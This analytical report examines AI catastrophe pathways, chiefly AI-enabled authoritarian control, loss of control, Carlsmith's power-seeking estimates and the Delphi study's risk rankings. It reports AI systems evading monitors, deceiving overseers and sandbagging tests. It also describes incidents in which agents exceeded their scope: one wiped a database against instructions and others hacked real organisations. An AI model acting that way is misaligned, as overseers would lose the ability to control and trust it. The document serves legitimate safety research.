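Courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary employees would probably resist a takeover. Davidson notes that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be as well. This makes an ordinary military coup very unlikely, but it protects less against gradual change. Hungary, for example, has become more autocratic without a military coup. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also warns that power could become concentrated gradually without anyone deliberately trying to seize it.

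Rival AI companies could limit one another's power if several had similar systems. Forethought agrees that the risk of a takeover is much higher with a single leading developer. But rivals can prevent a takeover only if they learn about it in time and are willing to help its opponents. A head of state could buy systems from all of them or put pressure on each, so competition protects better against a takeover by one company than by a government.

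It would be a mistake to assume that every route to authoritarian control becomes possible at the same date, because some need more advanced AI than others. Critics can reasonably object that Forethought's scenario requires AI far beyond today's. Forethought acknowledges that its argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons development. The objection is strongest for robot armies and weakest for surveillance, since the Chinese study used data from the 2010s. Heads of state might also benefit from AI that is merely good at drafting laws, finding loopholes and monitoring officials.

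AI could also strengthen checks on power. Legislators could use it to search thousands of government contracts for abuses, and systems from several developers could monitor one another. Forethought recommends giving several branches of government and independent auditors access to the best models. The timing of access matters, because a legislature that gets a model a year after the president may be too late to act as a check.

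Wider access also conflicts with other safety goals, because each additional organisation that can use a model skilled at hacking gives criminals another place to steal or misuse it. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, giving hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, and putting weapons research under several government bodies. This seems better than one rule for all capabilities, although the capabilities may be hard to separate, since a model that can plan a campaign may also be able to write an exploit.

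### What to track instead of a benchmark

No benchmark can serve as a key risk indicator for authoritarian control. A test can measure whether a model plans well or finds software flaws, but the risk also depends on who can give the model orders and who can stop the people giving them. A government could raise the risk by changing the command rules for its drones, without changing any test score. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly in tests. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so analysts have no cases with which to check what a score means.

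*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose it to 41.3% when a whole society would.

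These results concern one safeguard, and a company's leaders could use a version of the model without safeguards. The models also refused 20.3% of the control requests, which would not have shifted any power, so some refusals probably reflect general caution. Each test was a single message that did not specify how the user would gain power.

Analysts can get better indicators from contracts, command rules and records of access:

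| Part of the chain | What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Military automation | How much of the force can operate without soldiers, and how many independent suppliers it has | One supplier provides most autonomous systems |
| Loyalty | What systems must do when an order conflicts with the law, and what independent audits find | The rules are secret, or auditors cannot examine training data |
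| Access | How long developers use a model before outsiders can, and who has it without restrictions | Executives or ministers have it, but legislators and auditors do not |
| Surveillance | Purchases after protests, links between government databases and how often staff overrule the system | Police gain access to health, tax or welfare records |
| Resistance | The independence of courts, election officials and the press | A leader replaces independent officials with loyalists or AI systems |

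The most useful single measure of the risk of a military takeover may be the smallest number of people who could together command enough force to carry one out. Suppose 10% of the forces would be enough. If 20 officers each controlled 5%, at least two would have to agree. If a reform gave one officer 15%, that officer could act alone, even though the army had bought no new weapons. Forethought recommends a rule that nobody should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and this measure would show whether a country follows it.

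Outsiders can collect some of this information. Beraja and colleagues based their study on procurement records, and research groups such as the V-Dem Institute publish assessments of democratic institutions. Military command rules and access inside AI companies are harder to observe, so legislators or auditors would need a legal right to inspect them.

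## Loss of control

In a loss of control, nobody controls the AI systems, whereas a leader who seizes power with loyal AI systems still controls them. The AI system may itself be the threat actor, or there may be no threat actor, because people can lose control if they stop checking what their systems do. This is partly why Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling".

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a distinction between active and passive loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. Active loss of control means that an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. It has five links:

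- divergence: the system pursues something that people did not intend;
- capability: it can act on this in the real world;
- failed oversight: people don't notice, or can't stop it in time;
- persistence: they cannot quickly regain control;
- damage: the system's actions cause severe harm.

Passive loss of control means that people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It has four:

- delegation: people hand decisions to AI systems, usually for good reasons;
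- dependence: organisations can no longer work without those systems;
- erosion: people lose the skill, information or will to overrule them;
- entrenchment: nobody can take the decisions back at an acceptable cost, even when the results are harmful.

### Degrees of lost control

Definitions of loss of control differ in how much control people must lose. The EU's Code of Practice includes any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain control.

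*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation Apollo Research, compares these definitions. In one of its examples, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after people had told it to change nothing. The Code's definition, read literally, covers this accident, but the International AI Safety Report's does not, because people easily regained control.

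To find out what researchers usually mean by the term, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. The researchers used these to propose three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Boundary | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
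| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues therefore reserve "loss of control" for the upper two degrees and call today's accidents deviations, although they accept that some may be early warnings.

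The scale is supposed to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both. An AI system that spread to thousands of computers and did little there would be very hard to remove, but it would count as a deviation because it caused little financial damage. The scale also leaves out human disempowerment, which the researchers considered too uncertain for their method. It therefore works better for active loss of control than for passive loss of control. The four extinction scenarios may also be overrepresented, because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

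### Motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turn the first three links of the active version into something they can measure. They borrow from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. Their equivalents for an AI system are:

- misaligned motive, meaning that it pursues objectives that people did not intend, such as preserving itself or gaining power;
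- harm-enabling capability, such as working for long periods without help or finding flaws in software;
- monitoring evasion, which includes recognising that someone is watching, deceiving them and interfering with controls.

The researchers divide these into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 sets of tasks. They combine the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each factor, then multiply the three scores, on the assumption that loss of control needs all three factors. For example, a model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would have an overall score of 0.112. The overall score is not a probability, so a score of 0.17 does not mean that people have a 17% chance of losing control of the model.

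The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. They averaged 0.71 for recognising their situation, including whether someone was monitoring them, but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for deliberately hiding their abilities. Capability did not explain all the differences between models, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.2. When three of Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their motive scores rose by 18% to 33%.

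To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and escaped detection by an automated monitor. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

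This is useful evidence that tests that need fairly few resources can show which models need closer examination, but weaker evidence about loss of control outside the laboratory. The researchers built each scenario from the same aspects that made up the score, so some correlation was likely. At least some scenarios also wrote a harmful goal, or strong pressure towards one, into the model's instructions. These scenarios show what a model does when it has a harmful goal, but not how often it develops one without such instructions. The monitor was an older model, and a better one might have caught more.

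Huang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could guide safeguards. They retrained one Qwen model to correct its worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22%.

Multiplying the factors would give a system with no misaligned motive a score of zero, however badly it malfunctioned. Stix and colleagues instead allow for two triggers, misalignment and ordinary malfunction, so in their view even perfectly aligned systems would leave some risk. They call a society vulnerable once AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if either trigger occurs. They also argue that such a society would very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but they give neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can yet check that claim.

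### Handing over decisions one at a time

Suppose each year a benefits office lets AI take over 15% of the decisions its staff still make. After ten years, the staff make about 20% of the decisions. No single year's change looks alarming, and each may speed up the service. But by the end the office may have too few experienced people to judge whether the AI is right, and no practical way to return the decisions to staff.

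*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, voting and consumer choice could lose much of their force without any AI system rebelling. In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, which draws on this scenario, companies adopt AI widely, it displaces human labour, and people end up unable to earn a living or influence what happens to them, even if nobody wanted that result.

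Sudden and gradual loss of control require safeguards at different stages. In Chin's sudden version, developers have to stop or change course before they build a system far more capable than people, because they may not get another chance. The gradual version is much harder to stop at its source, because people want the useful abilities that create the hazard. Most safeguards would have to come later, through limits on where organisations use AI and protection for people who lose their income.

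There is little direct evidence for the gradual pathway. When work was automated in the past, people usually moved into jobs that machines could not do, and the argument depends on AI leaving too few of those. Researchers could look for early steps in the pathway by measuring how often staff overrule an AI system, or how long an organisation could operate without it. Even then, they might be unable to say when people lost control, which Stix and colleagues call a creeping problem.

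### Where the control loop fails

STPA, the method that treats safety as a control problem, can represent both kinds of loss in one diagram. Barrett and colleagues apply it to a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains AI. They went through each part of the loop of commands and feedback and listed ways in which it could fail, including these:

- regulators or developers never set a necessary limit, because the technology moves too fast or they cannot agree;
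- supervisors know that they should switch the system off, but their organisation depends on it;
- the organisation drops a safeguard after a period without accidents;
- the AI acts faster than the supervisors can respond;
- the supervisors misjudge what the AI can do or what it is pursuing;
- the AI ignores commands or distorts the information that comes back.

Several of these failures involve no misbehaviour by the AI. A shutdown can fail because the system resists it or because a hospital cannot treat patients without the system. The two cases need different remedies, and testing the model would help only with resistance. Supervisors can also lose control by overestimating an AI system and giving it work it cannot do.

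Control often degrades long before anything goes wrong, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so a period without incidents is poor evidence of safety. Organisations become complacent, and supervisors' understanding of the system goes out of date. When an incident then exposes several weaknesses at once, investigators may fix its immediate cause but leave the weaknesses in place.

The researchers applied their list to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. They found it straightforward to use, but did not compare it with other methods. Their analysis covers one human controller and a system already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves and situations in which nobody is in charge. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. These omissions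 matter because many of the worst scenarios have one or more of these features.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that active loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and permanent disempowerment. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy.

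The argument rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursued the wrong objective would have a reason to acquire resources and prevent people from stopping it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up.

He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

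| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
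| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes can produce such an increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises gives 12%.

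The fourth line deserves as much attention as the last, because Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance of at least $1 trillion in damage by 2070. That much damage is ten times the financial threshold for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey, and it would be at least a bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. Quoting only the 5% leaves out nearly two-thirds of the catastrophes Carlsmith's estimate includes.

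Disagreement about the third and fifth premises matters most. If either were certain, the total in the table would rise to 13%, and if both were, to 32%. If the first premise were certain, the total would rise only to 8%. The risk therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and on whether people can correct the failures of those that do.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises these premises and adds the premise that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from deployment. Such a system could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The high awareness scores in Huang and colleagues' study suggest that current models already have part of this ability.

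### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a shorter version of the argument and reached a very different figure. He gave its three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He thought this was probably still too low, partly because he might not have allowed enough for the "multi-stage fallacy".

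People who make this objection accept that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but doubt that anyone estimates them properly. Suppose an expert thinks each of four later steps has a 50% chance today, which gives 6% for all four. If the first step happened, she would have learned something about the world, perhaps that companies take more risks than she expected. She might then put the next step at 80%. If she did this for all four steps, the total would be 41%. An expert who forgets to account for what she would have learned, or who avoids high numbers because they sound overconfident, will produce a total that is too low. Adding more steps makes the error worse.

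A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that need several conditions at once from disasters that any one of several conditions could cause. A disaster may mix the two, for example if it requires either both A and B or only C. Soares gave some weight to catastrophes that would not satisfy every premise, such as the accidental deployment of a dangerous system that nobody found attractive. Carlsmith suggested others, including a system that researchers built out of scientific curiosity. If such routes had an independent 4% chance, they would raise a 5% estimate to about 9%.

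In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that multi-stage estimates raise this problem, but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. Someone who hears a vivid story about an AI takeover may find it likely without noticing that it contains six separate assumptions. The bias can also make estimates too pessimistic. If survival required six safeguards to work and each had an 80% chance of working, the chance of survival would be only 26%, which a critic could call too low for the same reason.

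The number of steps explains only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. If the relevant AI systems are built by 2070, Carlsmith's original numbers give an 8% chance of catastrophe and Soares's give 90%. Soares expects that a system that reasons well enough could gain an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the world, and that this ability might arrive suddenly. Carlsmith is less sure, and points out that early aircraft flew only a few hundred feet and improved over many years. If AI systems also improve gradually, people have more chances to notice failures and respond. Carlsmith also finds it harder to describe how AI could take over without extreme new technologies or unlimited hacking ability.

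### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about individual links. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

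The incident supports the capability link, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. It also supports the link on failed oversight. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had by then disclosed the attack. The evidence on motive is more limited. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI did not intend this, but it is far from a lasting desire for power. The incident does not support the persistence link, because OpenAI contained the agents.

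Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The company had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. The breaches again show capability and failed oversight, but they are little evidence of motive, since a model that attacks the wrong target because of a faulty test may be doing its task as it understood it. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the supervisors had a mistaken picture of the system they were controlling.

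The UK's AISI provides better evidence about divergence because it measured how often the behaviour occurred. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so the tests do not show that Astra would have escaped real oversight or caused damage.

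| Incident | Links it supports | Links it does not support | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Capability, failed oversight, limited divergence | Persistence, catastrophic damage | Deviation |
| Anthropic models and real organisations | Capability, failed oversight | Clear divergence, persistence, catastrophic damage | Deviation |
| AISI's tests of Astra | Divergence, capability in simulation | Failed oversight, persistence, damage | None: no real harm |

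The two real-world entries are classed as deviations because the known harm was limited and people stopped it. That classification depends partly on luck, since the same failure could have reached a hospital or a power company. The incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers had given their models attacking tasks. Without knowing how many such tests ran safely, nobody can use the incidents to estimate a rate for ordinary use.

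### How developers rate the risk

Developers have mostly described the risk from misalignment in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. That rating could mean 1% or one in a million. The report also covered a model less capable than those involved in the 2026 incidents.

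OpenAI has since shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This decision is more informative than a verbal rating. A model can often exceed its instructions and still have a very low chance of causing a catastrophe, because the later steps needed to cause one remain unlikely. But each company judges its own models, often with evidence outsiders cannot see, and has a commercial interest in releasing them.

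### The sceptics' case

The argument that AI systems will seek power comes partly from mathematical results. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two prominent models, one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and another by Turner and colleagues. Even if the mathematics were sound, a proof that power helps with most possible goals would not establish which goals training produces, or whether a system would pursue them by any available means.

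Sceptics can also point out that few scenarios describe what would physically happen. Chin observes that writers on sudden loss of control tend to present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligent system, without setting out the steps that would lead to it. Only 12 of Stix and colleagues' 40 scenarios were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Carlsmith himself finds the popular analogy with chimpanzees weak. In that analogy, people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, but chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

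On this view, the 2026 incidents are ordinary engineering failures. The models pursued narrow objectives, people found out within days or months, and the companies changed their practices. If AI continues to fail visibly at small scale, developers can learn from each failure before the next system arrives.

This is a good argument against treating the incidents as proof that catastrophe is near. It is less reassuring about systems that recognise tests and hide their objectives, because developers cannot learn from failures they don't see. But the worry about such systems is also hard to test, because an absence of incidents would fit both a safe system and a deceptive one. Evidence could help decide between the two views if, for example, a model kept pursuing the same unintended goal across unrelated tasks and resisted correction after people discovered it. None of the 2026 incidents described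 here shows that.

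## Comparing and ranking the risks

Governments and AI companies can't guard against every catastrophe at once, so they have to decide which of the four pathways should get money and staff first. The existing estimates don't settle this, because they measure different things. Halstead and Righetti estimated the yearly damage from computer worms, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and the persuasion experiments measured shifts in opinion. Even with perfect estimates, the order of the risks would depend on what people rank them by.

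### Ways to rank

Suppose risk A has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and risk B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. Spending $10 million a year on safeguards would halve the likelihood of A but reduce the likelihood of B by only a twentieth.

| Measure | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | 10% | 0.1% | A |
| Expected damage in a year | $100 million | $200 million | B |
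| Yearly chance of losing at least $100 billion | 0 | 0.1% | B |
| Expected damage avoided by spending $10 million | $50 million | $10 million | A |

Likelihood is useful to incident responders, since they will deal with A about once a decade and will probably never see B. Expected damage suits an organisation that could absorb either loss. An organisation that B would bankrupt should look at the chance of damage exceeding a catastrophic level, although the ranking depends on the level it chooses. A would rank first if that level were $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

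Irreversibility matters because a permanent harm keeps adding up. Suppose risk C is a 0.05% yearly chance that a small group seizes power and then does $20 billion of harm each year it rules. If people remove the group after ten years, the expected damage is $100 million, the same as from A. If the group rules for a century, it is $1 billion, five times as much as from B. Putting a price on dictatorship is crude, but the example shows why analysts who count only a few years of damage will rank permanent harms too low.

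According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm (impact weighted by likelihood) and to divide their effort in the same proportion. Under that rule, risk B would get twice as much money as risk A, even though the first $10 million would prevent five times as much damage if spent on A. It would be better to use expected harm to decide which risks to study, and to rank safeguards by what they achieve for their cost.

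### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published one of the few systematic comparisons of AI risks, a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts assessed the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository, but each estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

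For each risk, the experts each divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

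The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, together with misalignment and disinformation. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
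| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | Shown only in a chart | 5% to 10% |

Some of these figures are inferred from other results. The paper reports that mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. The range of 5% to 10% for disinformation and for false information comes from the findings that, with mitigations, every risk stayed above 5% and only five stayed above 10%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were among those five. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

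The confidence intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts. Such experts probably worry more about dangerous capabilities than about false information, but the half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to show which of those two worries them more.

Misalignment is missing from the study's top five even though its chance of catastrophe is higher than that of false information. The top five is based on average severity, which treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no larger than the step from level 1 to level 2. For instance, a risk certain to cause severe harm (level 4) would average 4, while a risk with equal chances of negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophe (level 5) would average only 3. For readers mainly concerned with catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is a better basis for ranking the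 risks.

Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Weapons and power centralisation rank near the top on every measure in the study, which is better evidence that they should be priorities than first place on any single measure.

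### What mitigation changes

The difference between the two scenarios is the closest the study comes to measuring how much effort would help. Mitigations reduce the chance of catastrophe by nearly three-fifths for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

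These reductions don't show which risks are most cost-effective to reduce. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. They also did not ask what the measures would cost or which would work. A large reduction might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or that the risk was higher to begin with.

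Experts in the study also judged AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable to the risks, and companies that provide computing power and data among the least. They rated information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. They considered the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing the risks. This difference between who is vulnerable and who is responsible gives developers a weak incentive to act, because a company that slows down to add safeguards bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

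### Categories that do not match the pathways

None of the study's percentages is an estimate for one of the four pathways.

| Pathway | Closest categories in the study | Why they do not match |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks | Also includes biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons |
| Mass persuasion | Disinformation and influence; false information; loss of consensus reality | The first also includes surveillance and censorship, and the second covers errors that nobody intended |
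| Authoritarian control | Power centralisation | Also includes unfair distribution of wealth; surveillance belongs to another category |
| Loss of control | AI misalignment; loss of human agency | The split resembles active and passive loss of control, but part of the active version falls under dangerous capabilities |

The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore come mostly from fear of engineered diseases. If the experts were consistent, their estimate for a catastrophic cyberattack alone would be no higher than 21.0%, but it could be much lower. The 18.0% for power centralisation likewise isn't an estimate for an AI-enabled coup alone, since an expert could have reached it by expecting extreme inequality.

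"Dangerous capabilities" describes a hazard, so it overlaps with all four pathways without matching any one of them. The definition includes deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and a system's ability to spread copies of itself, whether a criminal misuses these abilities or the system acts on its own.

### How far to trust the percentages

The panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, who may have chosen the field because the risks worried them. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. We don't know what the people who declined think, but if they would have put a risk at 8% and the fifth who accepted put it at 21%, the average for everyone invited would be about 11%. Experts may also be especially worried about risks in their own specialities.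 Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

Catastrophe also means different things in different columns of the severity scale. An authoritarian takeover counts only as "severe", and the top level requires global democratic collapse or an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. A $100 billion loss reaches the top level even though it is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%.

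The study did not specify a baseline either. The question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. A panellist commenting on one of the discrimination categories asked whether this meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. A fraud that criminals would have committed anyway counts only under the first reading, so two experts who expected the same future could give different answers.

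The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events. An average can also hide disagreement, and on severity, the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Press coverage missed some of these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". The study's 21.5% is the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, not the chance that AI acquires them. The study also counts a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies as catastrophic harm.

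The research team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also goes further than the data allow when it states that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. The paper supports a similar claim with guidelines from American agencies that manage dams, but engineers can base their estimates on past dam failures. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the experts overestimated the risk from dangerous capabilities tenfold, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 2% over five years, which is high for harm on this scale.

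### Forecasters give lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments recruit both specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also report estimates from earlier tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030. Their own experts gave an estimate of 21.5%, about 60 times the top of that range.

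Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The tournaments' threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a catastrophe five times less likely, an event 800 times as deadly would be about 107 times less likely. That would reduce the Delphi study's 21.5% to 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range. If each tenfold increase made it only three times less likely, the result would be 0.9%, and a real disagreement would remain. Nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as deaths increase, and the Delphi study's figure also includes catastrophes that cause loss of money or freedom rather than deaths.

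Saeri and colleagues also found their results consistent, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. This is a loose match, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent. They cite a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the study's, while its threshold for financial loss is twice as high.

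Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Specialists know more about how a particular failure could happen, but they may also find that failure easier to imagine. Superforecasters have better records on ordinary questions, but their skill is hard to test on events that have never happened. Where the two groups differ, it seems safer to keep both estimates than to average them, and to ask whether using one rather than the other would change a decision.

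The International AI Safety Report 2026 belongs to a series that Saeri and colleagues describe as a catalogue of threats, from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control. A catalogue can present the evidence for each risk without measuring deaths, financial losses and lost freedom on one scale, but it does not show a finance minister how to divide a budget.

### Adding risks that overlap

Suppose three catastrophes have probabilities of 20%, 15% and 10%. The chance that at least one happens depends on how they are related.

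| Relationship | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nested: the less likely ones happen only when the most likely one does | The largest of the three | 20% |
| Independent | 1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9) | 38.8% |
| Mutually exclusive: no two can happen together | 20% + 15% + 10% | 45% |

The same problem affects the Delphi study. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they did not ask for a joint probability and expect catastrophes to be correlated. The estimates imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the figure for the likeliest single risk.

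Overlap is especially likely because the study's list includes different stages of the same chain of events. For example, a race between companies could lead one of them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use for a cyberattack that regulators were too slow to prevent. Experts on competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure could each count this catastrophe in their own category. Comparing the four percentages would then treat contributing causes of one event as separate risks.

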